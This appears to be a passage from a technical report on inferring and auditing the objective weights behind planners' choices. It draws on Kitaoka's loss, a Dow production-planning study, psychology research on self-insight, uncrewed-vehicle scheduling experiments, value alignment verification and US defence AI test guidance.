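The ordinary suboptimality loss compares the chosen plan with the best feasible plan. Kitaoka's loss first replaces the chosen plan with the best plan that is no worse on any objective:

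$$\ell^{OS}_w(s,x) = \min_{y \in X(s),\; y \preceq x} F_w(s,y) \;-\; \min_{y \in X(s)} F_w(s,y)$$

Here *y* ⪯ *x* means that plan *y* is at least as good as plan *x* on every objective. The loss is zero exactly when one of the best plans under the proposed weights matches or beats the planner's choice on every objective.

Suppose a careless planner chooses plan F, which takes 55 minutes with an expected loss of 6%, when A, B and C are also available. (This is not the 33-minute plan F from the satisficing example.) B takes 50 minutes with an expected loss of 4%, so it is better than F on both counts, and no non-negative weight can make F the best plan.

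| Weight *w* | Best plan | Ordinary loss | Kitaoka's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 11 | 4 |
| 5/3 | A or B | 8.3 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 0 |
| 20/3 | B or C | 18.3 | 0 |
| 8 | C | 25 | 4 |

With the weight on minutes fixed at 1, the ordinary loss is lowest at *w* = 5/3. It rises at higher weights because F's two extra percentage points of expected loss count for more. Kitaoka's loss is zero for every weight from 5/3 to 20/3, including the intended 2. At either end of that range, B ties with A or C, so the solver might return one of those plans instead, and neither beats F on both minutes and expected loss. An analyst should therefore choose a weight inside the range.

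The new loss also avoids the scale problem that arose when two planners disagreed. If the weights must sum to 1, as they do in Kitaoka's experiments, minimizing the ordinary loss gives 20/3 instead of 5/3, but the range in which the new loss is zero stays the same.

Kitaoka compared the two losses on five problems, using three search methods for each, and measured how far the solver's plan fell short of the observed one, added up over the objectives on which it was worse. The new loss did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In a simulated packing problem, Kitaoka took the best solution under known weights and randomly reduced some of its quantities, so that a solution at least as good on every objective always existed. With the simplest search method, training with the new loss produced weights that met its goal in 76% to 98% of runs, depending on problem size. Training with the ordinary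 loss met that goal in 16% of runs at the smallest size and none at the others. The new loss did worse only on the same packing problem with a different search method, which probably ran out of time before it converged.

The new loss also did well on two problems built from real citation records. With the simplest search method, it won 92 of 100 runs on one and 81 of 100 on the other. But all these experiments measured success by the goal the new loss was designed for. They show that it finds weights whose plans match or beat the observed ones, but not whether those weights are close to what anyone intended. For one class of discrete problems, Kitaoka proves that equal weights on every objective always bring the new loss to zero, whatever the planner chose, so a loss of zero on such a problem does not reveal the planner's priorities.

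There is also a guarantee for new missions, provided they come from the same mix as the recorded ones. Suppose the learned weights give a single best plan on each of 1,000 recorded missions, and this plan always matches or beats the planner's. With two objectives and at most three plans that the solver could return, Kitaoka's bound implies with 95% confidence that the weights will fail to do this on no more than about 7% of new missions.

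This method removes errors that make a plan worse on every objective, such as a needless detour that takes longer and exposes the aircraft to more danger. It cannot correct a habit of choosing A or C. Every alternative to A is slower, and every alternative to C has a higher expected loss, so no other plan is at least as good as A on both counts, and the same is true of C. The new loss is therefore the same as the ordinary one for these choices. On the log with 70 choices of B and 30 hurried choices of A, the method again gives 5/3. It also gives at least 20/3 for a planner who keeps C out of attachment or because of a rule the model leaves out.

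A sensible compromise can also distort the estimate. Suppose a planner chooses a plan that takes 60 minutes with an expected loss of 3%. None of A, B and C beats it on both counts, but no weight makes it the best plan, because B scores better when *w* is below 10 and C scores better when *w* is above 5. Kitaoka gives a similar example and shows that the new loss stays above zero for every weight. Here the new loss is lowest at *w* = 20/3, so one reasonable choice would pull the estimate far above the intended 2.

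The method can also discard a plan that was better in some way the model leaves out. If plan F kept the aircraft away from a crowded evacuation route, the planner may have had a good reason to prefer it to B. Before using the new loss, an analyst can count the logged plans that an alternative beats on every listed objective, and ask the planners about a few of them. If there are hardly any such plans, the new loss will give nearly the same weights as the ordinary one.

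## Comparing learned weights with what planners say

After fitting weights to a plan log, an analyst can ask the planners whether the weights match what they were trying to do. Their answers come from outside the log, so they can reveal mistakes that the fit cannot. In the production-planning study at Dow, Dixit and colleagues turned the learned weights into plain statements and asked an expert planner to judge each one.

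### Eleven statements about a chemical plant

The plant makes eight products on one production unit, in a fixed order that repeats in cycles. Planners decide how many batches of each product to make before moving on to the next. Each run of batches is called a campaign. Longer cycles mean more stock, which costs money to hold but protects against unexpected demand.

Dow provided 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. Dixit and colleagues fitted the weights to 50 of them and tested the predictions on the other 20, repeating this for five random splits. Several planners made the plans, but the researchers assumed they all shared one objective. If the planners had different objectives, the learned weights could be a compromise between them.

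The researchers took candidate objectives from an interview with a Dow planner and used seven of them: the cost of holding stock, four penalties for having too little or too much of a product at the start or end of its campaign, a penalty for cycles outside the usual length, and a penalty for gaps in production. They scaled the objectives so that they could compare the weights directly.

The cost of holding stock received a weight of zero, even though it was the only objective with a known price. A model that minimised this cost alone predicted much less stock than the planners kept. The expert planner confirmed that planners never calculate holding costs and instead aim to keep stock within set ranges, but added that these costs still matter. The penalties for too much stock may already have part of the same effect, and the fitting method also favours models with few non-zero weights. If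 designers took the zero to mean that holding stock costs nothing, and later dropped the ranges, nothing would make the solver limit stock.

The planner accepted nine of the 11 statements.

| Statement drawn from the model | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Planners do not directly consider the cost of holding stock | True |
| Avoiding too little stock matters more than avoiding too much | True |
| Stock at the end of a campaign gets more attention than at the start | False |
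| Consistent cycle lengths are important | True |
| Planners strongly want to reduce downtime | True |
| Planners carefully balance production gaps against stock targets | False |
| Planners focus on the earlier part of the plan | True |
| Avoiding low stock matters more in earlier periods | True |
| Consistent cycle lengths matter more in later periods | True |
| Stock at the start of a campaign gets more attention than at the end | True |
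| Planners focus on some products more than others | True |

Some of this agreement was predictable. Cycle length and downtime were in the model because a planner had said they might matter. The statement about stock at the start of a campaign is the reverse of one the planner rejected, so the planner's acceptance of it added little.

A planner can also accept a statement of this kind when the weight behind it is wrong, because many of the statements only show which objective counts for more. With a weight of either 5/3 or 2, a percentage point of expected loss counts for more than a minute.

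### Why the planner rejected two statements

The model gave production gaps about the same weight as irregular cycles, and less weight than stock shortages. Dixit and colleagues inferred that planners weigh the benefit of avoiding a gap against their stock targets. The planner said they don't, because idling the plant is so rarely worthwhile that planners do not normally consider it, even when running the plant risks high stock costs. The weight on gaps should therefore have been much higher.

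This is probably because a few of the 70 plans contained gaps, most of them short. Suppose there are 50 training plans. In 48 of them there is no gap, and adding one would have reduced the stock penalties by at most 3 points. The other two each have a gap that happens to reduce those penalties by 5 points. Any weight on gaps from 3 to 5 then makes all 50 plans optimal. If the planner would accept a gap only to save 50 points, the true weight is 50, but that weight gives a total loss of 90 on the two plans with gaps, so the fit does not select it. Adding thousands of plans without gaps would not change this, just as one hurried choice of plan A was enough to hold the weight on losses at 5/3.

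Dixit and colleagues do not know why the gaps occurred, but suggest that the cause may have been something outside the model. The log records planned production, so a breakdown would appear in it only if the planners already knew about it. Another planner may have been less strict about gaps than the one the researchers interviewed. Or the gaps may have been in distant periods that nobody had planned carefully. An outside cause should be added to the model as a constraint, a difference between planners requires separate weights, and a careless gap should not count as evidence of a preference. With so few gaps, an analyst could ask about each one and then refit the model.

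The planner's other objection was about timing. With one weight per objective for the whole plan, shortages at the end of a campaign seemed to matter more than shortages at the start. The planner said that planners look at both and, if anything, put the start first, because they have more chances to change the end in later revisions of the plan.

Dixit and colleagues noticed that their predictions became less accurate for later periods, so they divided each plan into four parts of 50 periods and let the weights differ between them. The order of the weights then reversed, and shortages at the start of a campaign now had the higher weight, especially in the early parts of the plan. The first model had used the same weights for current orders and distant forecasts, although the planners treated these differently.

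The usual checks might not have caught this mistake. A simpler model with only the holding cost and the four stock penalties had ranked those five weights in the same order as the seven-objective model, so the wrong ranking looked stable. The mistake would also have mattered in practice, because the plant carries out only the first few periods of a plan before the planners revise it, and the wrong ranking was furthest from the new estimates in the early periods.

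The reversal is the most encouraging result of the interview, because the planner's reasoning matched a more accurate model that the researchers had a separate reason to build. But an analyst who keeps adding weights until the planner approves will probably get approval eventually, whether or not the weights are right. Four sets of seven weights already make 28, and letting them also vary by product could bring the total to 224.

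### What agreement leaves open

When the weights could also vary by product, some products had much higher weights than others. The planner agreed that planners focus more on some products because profit margins differ and some customers have priority. But nobody told the researchers which products those were, and they declined to interpret the product weights as priorities.

Their example of another explanation is a sales forecast that is always too low. Suppose the forecast for a product is 100 units and customers regularly order 120. An experienced planner will keep about 20 extra units, and a model that contains only the forecast will account for them with a high weight on avoiding shortages. If the company then corrects the forecast, a solver with the learned weight will stock 120 units and then add more. The same could happen if planning software underestimates flight times over mountains.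 Planners who send an extra vehicle there are correcting the software, but the fitted weights could make it look as if they value mountain rescues more than others.

A planner's explanation can match a specific weight without showing that the weight reflects intent. The weight on consistent cycle lengths rose in later periods, and the planner explained that regular cycles help protect against uncertain demand. But the weight would also rise if planners just filled the distant periods with standard cycles. They may have done so, since the planner also said that later periods are not worth much effort when the forecast will almost certainly change. Both explanations may be partly true, and a planner used to regular cycles would find the first one natural either way.

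The planner's reason for preferring too much stock to too little has a similar weakness. The planner considers losing sales by running out worse than paying to hold stock that nobody buys. This is plausible, but the same planner said that planners never calculate holding costs, so the judgement does not rest on a comparison of the two amounts. Someone with enough time could compare them and might choose a different level of stock.

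A second planner from the same plant may have the same habit and explain it the same way. The group that checks the weights should therefore include someone who knows what the plans are for but did not learn the local routine, such as the manager responsible for lost sales.

### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people can accurately describe how they make decisions. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, recount that in a 1971 review, Slovic and Lichtenstein considered stated weights usually poor. Nisbett and Wilson repeated that view in an influential 1977 paper, although newer studies had begun to contradict it.

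Most such studies compare the weights people state with weights inferred from their judgements, so neither set is known to be right. John and Edwards avoided this problem by teaching people the weights. In their first experiment, nine undergraduates guessed the prices of 100 diamonds from ratings for cut, colour, clarity and carat weight, and a computer showed them the true price after each guess. The price was 500 plus 200 times the rating for cut, 50 times colour, 100 times clarity and 400 times carat weight, with a random error added. The students then ranked the four attributes and estimated how many times more important each one was than another.

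Across two experiments with 17 people, values calculated from the stated weights closely matched values calculated from the true weights. The guesses were less accurate. In the second half of the first experiment, the median correlation between a student's guesses and the true prices was 0.76, and three of the nine students stated weights that did not fit their own recent guesses well.

These results suggest that people can sometimes describe a rule better than they apply it. If a commander has taught planners how to trade minutes against losses, asking them about that trade may come closer to the commander's intent than fitting weights to their choices. But correlation can be high even when someone ignores most of a rule. A student who priced the diamonds by carat weight and ignored the other three attributes would have scored 0.84.

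Stated weights also work better for some people than for others. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* found that stated weights gave nearly the same predictions as a fitted model when a person's stated policy was close to a weighted sum. The match depended strongly on whether the importance of one factor changed with the level of another. No single weight can describe the policy of a planner who ignores losses below 5% and refuses anything above 12%, even though that policy is clear.

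*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough recent evidence. Earlier researchers assumed that everyone weighs every attribute, so they may have mistaken people who used shortcuts for people who lacked insight into their own choices. Morris and colleagues fitted several models of choice to each person's decisions and found that only 40% of people weighed and added up all the attributes.

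In three of the five studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, and each option had nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
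| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who correctly reported their way of choosing | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of only 0.44. Their prediction for the last row, 36%, was almost exactly right. Guessing would give about 17%.

People were therefore better at reporting their weights than at reporting how they chose. This is a problem for anyone learning from a plan log, because they cannot tell from the log how planners chose. Asking planners whether they stop at the first acceptable plan is still useful, but many of their answers will be wrong.

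In the other two studies, 421 observers tried to work out another person's weights from that person's choices, with a bonus for accuracy. Their estimates had an average correlation with the fitted weights of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the correlations for the people who made the choices. So people seem to know something about their own decisions that they could not have learned by watching themselves. A planner is likely to be a better guide to the weights behind their own choice than a colleague who reads the log. The Dow planner was closer to an observer for plans that other people had made.

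Accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. How people chose, how well the model fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions all helped to predict accuracy, but together they explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Individual differences, such as reasoning ability or people's own ratings of their insight, did not reliably predict it, so an analyst can't tell from a planner's confidence whether to believe the answer. Participants also had two advantages that a planner explaining a mission from last spring lacks. They knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they answered straight after choosing.

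More basically, these results don't show whether the fitted weights match what planners intend. Morris and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it matched the weights fitted to the person's choices. A planner who knows that they neglect losses when they are busy would score well on this test, even though the fitted weight records a habit. How much weight the planner gave to losses is a different question from how much weight the solver should give them. In the log of 100 missions, the planner could truthfully answer 5/3 to the first question and 2 to the second.

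### Letting operators set the weights

An organisation can let operators choose the weights during the mission instead of inferring them and then asking planners about them. Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* with 30 participants, most of them students and only one of whom had served in the military. Each participant supervised a simulated team of two uncrewed search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles had to find ten hidden targets, track them and, when the rules allowed, destroy the hostile ones.

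Operators could select any of the solver's five objectives, which were covering new area, running searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. A selected objective had a weight of 1. Unselected objectives had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying targets, which had a weight of zero so that the solver would never plan a strike unprompted. Clare and colleagues did not let operators enter numbers, to avoid anchoring. For the same reason, an analyst who wants a planner's own weight should ask for it before showing the learned one.

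A third of the participants used a solver with a fixed objective, a third could select one objective at a time, and a third could select any combination. Everyone did two 20-minute missions. In one, the rules of engagement stayed the same throughout. In the other, they changed every five minutes:

| Minutes | Rules |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much area as possible. Tracking is low priority. Destroy nothing. |
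| 5–10 | Search two quadrants, then track known targets. Destroy nothing. |
| 10–15 | Track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets. |
| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

Control over the objective made no significant difference to overall performance, measured by the area covered, the targets found and tracked, and the hostile targets destroyed. The experiment had only ten people per group, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

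Operators who could select any combination were more aware of the situation than those with the fixed objective. They were better at reclassifying unknown targets after new intelligence arrived (p = 0.003) and answered more questions about the mission correctly, although the second difference was just short of significance (p = 0.057). The extra control did not measurably increase their workload. They rated their own performance and confidence highest, but their measured performance was no better, which is a reason for caution about self-reports.

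Users of the interface that allowed one objective at a time found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the rules had one clear goal. But three of the ten destroyed a target in the first ten minutes, when the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. This difference is only suggestive, because if violations were equally likely with every interface, all three violators would be in the same group about 9% of the time. Clare and colleagues could not say whether the cause was inexperience, poor training or the design. Whatever the cause, a ban on strikes should be a constraint that operators cannot switch off by selecting an objective.

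In this experiment, the weights operators chose often could not show what they wanted. Between minutes 10 and 15, for example, the rules ranked three objectives. Operators could not express that ranking with either interface, because the first let them select only one objective and the second let them select all three but only with equal weight.

Operators also used the settings to steer the solver. Those limited to one objective changed it 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 times for those who could combine objectives. They were trying different settings until the solver produced an acceptable plan, and their priorities probably did not change every 40 seconds. One participant who could combine objectives still felt the need "to trick it into doing things". An analyst who treated every setting as a statement of values would mistake these workarounds for priorities.

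Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft before take-off. The instructions encouraged them to destroy valuable targets and finish quickly. Some versions of the software let them change the weights on five factors: target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of missiles used. When plans were judged only by target value and time, the best came from a version that did not let them change the weights.

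In later discussions, participants confirmed that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered factors beyond the two in the instructions. They rated the version that gave them the most control highest. With six people, that ranking may be partly luck, but the discussions show that a score based on two objectives can miss factors that planners consider.

Whether these participants planned badly depends on whose intent matters. If the instructions left out risk by mistake, the participants improved the plans by considering it. But if a commander had deliberately accepted the risk to finish quickly, the participants replaced the commander's trade-off with their own. Their stated and learned weights could have agreed perfectly in either case, since both would reflect the participants' real concern about risk. To tell the two cases apart, an organisation would have to compare those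 weights with what the commander wanted.

### What a disagreement can establish

Suppose the planner in the three-plan example says that one percentage point of expected loss is worth two minutes, but the fit to the 100 missions gives 5/3 minutes. At least one of these numbers does not describe what the planner would want on reflection, but the difference alone does not show which. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) makes this point about psychological studies. Researchers infer one policy from people's judgements and get another by asking them. Either procedure can go wrong, so a mismatch does not prove that people lack insight.

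Analysts should compare a planner's stated weight with the whole range of weights that fit the planner's past choices, because a single estimate from that range can suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. If a planner has always chosen plan B from A, B and C, every weight from 5/3 to 20/3 fits the log. An analyst who reports the midpoint, about 4.2, may think it contradicts a planner who says 2, but 2 fits every choice equally well.

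When the stated weight is outside that range, the analyst can find the missions that conflict with it by calculating each mission's suboptimality loss under that weight. With a weight of 2, only the 30 hurried choices of A have a loss. At Dow, a very high weight on gaps would produce large losses on the few plans that contain gaps. The planner can then explain those decisions instead of having to justify the weight itself.

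The planner might say that B was the better plan on those 30 days but there was no time to look for it. The learned weight then reflects haste, and the solver should not use it. Or the planner might say that a minute was worth more on those days because other people were waiting for the same aircraft. The model then needs a separate weight for busy days, a correction that neither 2 nor 5/3 provides. If the planner reviews the 30 missions and would choose A again on all of them without such a reason, the stated weight is probably wrong.

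Planners' explanations can be wrong too, since people sometimes invent good reasons for things they did out of habit. They are still useful because the analyst can check the claims in them. If other people were waiting for the aircraft, the log or the duty roster should show it.

Agreement between stated and learned weights is harder to interpret than disagreement, because planners who are asked about their priorities may answer partly by remembering what they usually do. A habit in their past choices will then affect both weights. A planner who has kept plan C for years may sincerely say that safety is worth 20 minutes without ever having had a reason to consider whether it is.

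## Testing learned weights by experiment

When a habit affects both the plan log and the planner's own account, collecting more of either will not separate the habit from intent, but an experiment may. The organisation changes one condition, such as which plan is current, and checks whether the planner's choice changes with it. Because experiments take up planners' time, an audit of learned weights should begin with the log, which auditors can use to decide which experiments are worth running.

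### Refitting the log

The analyst first splits the log by conditions that might trigger a habit and fits each part separately. In the log of 100 missions, the unhurried choices of B fit any weight from 5/3 to 20/3, and the hurried choices of A fit any weight up to 5/3. If the overall estimate of 5/3 were right, the planner would be exactly indifferent between A and B, yet always pick A when hurried and B when unhurried.

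| Split by | Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Workload or time pressure | Lower weight on losses when busy | Haste, or minutes worth more on busy days |
| Current plan | Weight changes with the current plan | Attachment, or real disruption from changing plans |
| Standing rule | High weight only where the rule applies | A rule missing from the model, or more dangerous missions |
| Planner | Different weights | Personal habits, different orders or different missions |

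Finding no difference is also ambiguous, because a cell that is busy every day has no quiet missions to compare, and a habit shared by all its planners will affect every part of the log.

An analyst who splits a log in 20 ways should expect about one difference to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The analyst can check for this by shuffling the "busy" labels among the missions and refitting the weights 1,000 times. If the shuffled labels rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. The missions in each part should also offer similar options, because differences in the options could cause the gap.

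The analyst should report every weight that fits nearly as well as the best one. If an average loss of up to 0.6 minutes per mission is acceptable, any weight from about 1.5 to 2 fits the whole log. This range only just includes the intended weight, which reporting 5/3 alone would have excluded. Because choosing the tolerance requires judgement, the report should show the range for several tolerances.

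The last check is whether the log records the available options and the standing rules. If it doesn't, the analyst can refit the weight under each set of options and rules that may have applied. For a planner who always chose C, the weight is at least 20/3 if no rule applied, but it could be anything if there was a 2% limit on expected losses. When the weight depends this much on a missing fact, the analyst should look for that fact in old orders and duty rosters.

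### Changing the current plan and waiving the rule

The planner chose C on 100 missions, and each time C was already the current plan and a 2% guideline was in force. The planner may have a weight of 7, or may have a weight of 2 and have chosen C because they were reluctant to change plans or were obeying the guideline.

In an exercise, the organisers offer the same three plans but make B the current one. A planner reluctant to change plans keeps B. A rule-follower moves to C because B's expected loss of 4% exceeds the guideline, and so does a strongly loss-averse planner, because of the loss itself. When the commander then waives the guideline, with B still current, the rule-follower keeps B but the loss-averse planner still moves to C.

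| Condition | Loss-averse, w = 7 | Reluctant, w = 2 | Rule-follower, w = 2 | Loss-averse and reluctant, w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C current, guideline applies | C | C | C | C |
| B current, guideline applies | C | B | C | B |
| B current, guideline waived | C | B | B | B |
| No current plan, guideline waived | C | B | B | C |

The last column shows why the organisers need the fourth condition. A planner can be both loss-averse and reluctant to change plans, and will then keep B in both tests, just like a reluctant planner with a weight of 2. Only a fresh start reveals the difference. (If the 2% limit were binding, keeping B would break it, so the commander should waive it before the organisers change the current plan.)

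Some planners may keep following a waived rule out of habit, which would make them look loss-averse. To detect this, the organisers can offer the earlier choice between a 50-minute plan with an expected loss of 1.8% and a 53-minute plan with an expected loss of 1%. Both plans satisfy the rule, so only a truly loss-averse planner would choose the safer one.

The exercise can also show whether a planner's reluctance to change plans has a purpose. The organisers make C the current plan again, waive the guideline, and tell the planner that no vehicle has moved and no other unit has seen the plan. A planner with a weight of 2 who keeps plans only to avoid disruption should now switch to B, while one who still keeps C is probably attached to it.

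The plans should differ enough for the answers to be clear. At a weight of 7, C is only one minute better than B, so a loss-averse planner could easily choose B by mistake. If C takes 64 minutes instead of 70, it is seven minutes better than B at a weight of 7 and eight minutes worse at a weight of 2.

A single answer can still be misleading. Suppose loss aversion, reluctance and rule-following are equally likely beforehand, and planners pick the wrong plan 10% of the time. If the planner keeps B when B is current and the guideline applies, the probability of reluctance rises from 33% to 82%. If the planner does the same on a second mission that looks different, the probability rises to 98%, provided mistakes on the two missions are independent.

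When there are many planners, the organisers should assign the current plan, which serves as the default, at random. The default is then unrelated to what each planner would choose, which is one of the conditions for Goldin and Reck's method.

### Replaying a hurried decision

The organisers can rebuild the missions from the 30 busy days when the planner approved A, and give the planner ample time to decide. If the planner now chooses B, haste probably explains the original choices, and the analyst should leave them out when estimating the weight. If the planner chooses A again, the real weight may be low, or the planner may have recognised the mission and stood by the earlier decision. New names, slightly different numbers and a different list order make the missions harder to recognise.

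The replays should include missions on which the planner chose B without hurrying. If the planner changes 24 of 30 choices of A but only two of 30 choices of B, inconsistency alone doesn't explain the changes. The exercise itself could still have caused them, so another group of planners should replay the same missions against the original deadline.

The organisers should change the time available for planning without changing what a minute of the mission is worth. If other people were waiting for the aircraft on the original day, they should be waiting in the replay too. Otherwise, planners might switch to B only because the mission had become less urgent.

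### Choosing informative questions

A considered choice of B still allows any weight from 5/3 to 20/3. To narrow this range, the organisers can ask the planner to choose between two plans that tie at a weight in the middle of it. If one plan takes 25 minutes longer but reduces the expected loss by six percentage points, the two tie at a weight of about 4.2. Either answer rules out half the range. Five such questions, each aimed at the middle of the remaining range, reduce its width from 5 to about 0.16 if the planner makes no mistakes.

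With many weights, it is harder to see which question to ask next. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that chooses the situations in which to observe an expert. It first observes the expert in each available environment in turn, to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then selects the environment where the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the combinations of weights that are still uncertain. For a choice between two plans, their measure of information about *w* reduces to

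$$\beta\,d^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

where *d* is the difference in expected loss between the plans, *p* is the probability that the planner chooses one of them, and β is how reliably the planner chooses. The best questions therefore involve plans that differ greatly in expected loss but are almost equally attractive overall. With a weight of 2 and a β of 1, the measure is 7.1 for the earlier options D and E and 3.8 for A and B. For B and C it is less than 0.00001, because the planner would almost certainly choose B whether the weight was 2 or 2.5.

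Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts. With 100 mazes available, a version that skipped the initial round did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with the initial round caught up after about 60. Some of the most useful mazes had no reachable goal. The expert wandered at random in them, which showed that all the squares within reach were worth the same.

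The advantage was larger when some of the available environments were much more distinctive than others. In that case, the version without the initial round had a worst shortfall on 1,000 new environments that was 36% smaller than if it had taken the available environments in turn. The worst shortfall was only 9% smaller when the available environments were all about equally different from one another.

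The method assumes a nearly optimal expert whose β is known, and Villin and colleagues show that departures from this assumption add to the error. The method could therefore select questions well suited to measuring *w* and still measure a habit instead of intent. In an audit, the organisers should first choose questions that distinguish between the possible explanations, such as one that makes B the current plan, and then use questions that narrow the estimate of the weight.

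### Comparing weights by the plans they produce

The numerical distance between two weights doesn't reliably show how much the difference matters. Weights of 5/3 and 2 are close but lead to different choices between D and E, while weights of 2 and 6 both lead to B in the three-plan example. A better comparison is to run the solver with one set of weights over many missions and score the resulting plans with the other set. If the intended weight is 2, a solver that uses 5/3 picks D over E, and its plan scores one minute worse than the best one. On the earlier rescue with cheap quadcopters, a solver that uses 20/3 produces a plan that scores 17 minutes worse than the best one.

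Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, turned this idea into a short exam, which they compare to a driving test. They count a robot as aligned with a person if, in every situation *s*,

$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \varepsilon$$

where *R* is the person's objective, *V\** is the best achievable result by that objective, *V* with the superscript π′ is the result of the robot's behaviour, and ε is the permitted shortfall.

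With ε at zero, a weight can explain the person's choices without guaranteeing that the solver will make them. A weight of 5/3 explains a choice of B, but the solver could still return A because the two plans tie. For the three-plan mission, the exam only needs to check that the solver scores B strictly better than both A and C. A weight of 5/3 fails this exam, and a weight of 1.8 passes. But a weight of 1.8 still leads the solver to pick D over E, so the exam has to include every kind of mission on which the solver will be used.

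Brown and colleagues prove that exams like this can verify a robot's alignment if the tester knows their own objective exactly. Two questions were enough in a small simulated task where the robot had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. In a driving simulation, the software had to infer the tester's objective from preferences between pairs of routes. With simulated testers, the best exams classified every set of weights correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the tester had answered. A pilot study with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

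The proof assumes that the robot optimises its own objective, which is more plausible for a solver than for a human planner. It also assumes that the robot and the person use the same list of objectives. More importantly for an audit, the exam compares the solver with whatever objective the tester supplies. If a planner writes the exam from habitual choices, a solver with the same habit will pass.

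The analyst should also choose ε carefully. With a permitted shortfall of one minute, the solver that picks D over E passes, even though its plan's expected loss is six percentage points higher. The analyst should report the differences in minutes and in losses alongside the combined score.

### Whether people can judge a learned objective

Many organisations will want a commander or an experienced planner to approve the weights, which is only useful if that person understands them. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah's *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposes tests of this understanding for objectives that are weighted sums. In *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman developed four measures of how well a person's objective matches a machine's and tested them in an experiment with people. A statistical analysis of the results found two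 separate components: feature alignment, which is how similar the person's and machine's objectives and weights are, and policy alignment, which is how similar their behaviour is for a given objective.

A reviewer might accept that a percentage point of expected loss is worth 5/3 minutes without realising that the solver will then pick D over E. Reviewers should therefore see the weights, predict the solver's choice on several missions, and only then see what it chose and say whether they would want that choice.

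*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people understood objectives with more components less well and reported a higher workload. Giving them the components' weights directly worked at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information also raised workload. Among the other approaches, simplified summaries helped most, and they reduced workload when the objective was complex. For a solver with seven weights, reviewers could start with a summary such as "accepts a ten-minute delay to avoid six percentage points of loss" and look up the exact numbers when they need them. Sanneman cautions that a summary has to suit the task and the user.

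There is little other evidence on this. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, describes two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system to assess its alignment. One was by Sanneman and Shah, and the other was mainly about trust.

Another option is to ask people about plans instead of weights. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) compares a person's ranking of several behaviours with the ranking that an objective implies, so nobody has to know the true weights. A ranking can also narrow the possible weights much more than a single choice does. If a planner ranks the three plans B, A, C, the weight must be between 5/3 and 10/3, a range a third as wide as the one implied by choosing B alone. In the paper's user study, a domain expert supplied the ranking and the participants selected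 objectives. An audit could likewise have the commander rank the plans and the analyst select the weights.

### What official guidance covers

US guidance on testing military AI covers system performance much more fully than learned objectives. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic operating conditions. Testers measure qualities such as accuracy, robustness and how well people and machines work together. The manual defines AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and has no procedure for checking objectives that software has inferred. It also excludes reinforcement learning for now. It does require the program manager, who is in charge of acquiring the system, to ensure that testers can access the training data. The test strategy must also include data cards, documents that describe the data's sources,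 collection and processing. For a plan log, a data card could record whether the log includes the options on screen, the current plan and the rules in force.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that software trained on a reward that doesn't match mission success can learn the wrong behaviour, like office workers who do sloppy work because their employer rewards them for the number of forms they process. It also advises testers to check whether a system makes decisions "for the right reasons", because good outcomes in a test may not carry over to other conditions. But the guidebook leaves a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later editions, and does not focus on systems whose only AI is conventional software such as heuristic optimisation. That category probably includes a solver with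 hand-set weights, but it is less clear whether it includes one with learned weights.

A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that act physically and independently, and excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". It would therefore cover a solver that commands vehicles directly but not one that only suggests plans to a person, even if both used the same weights.

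More recent plans also emphasise performance. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reports that the Pentagon wants a common test system to compare people, AI and mixed teams on mission results and workload. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that officials intend to expand or cut autonomous systems based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat. Such exercises would be a good time to change defaults and waive rules. But a performance score that combines speed and losses needs its own weights, and these should not come from the planners' log.

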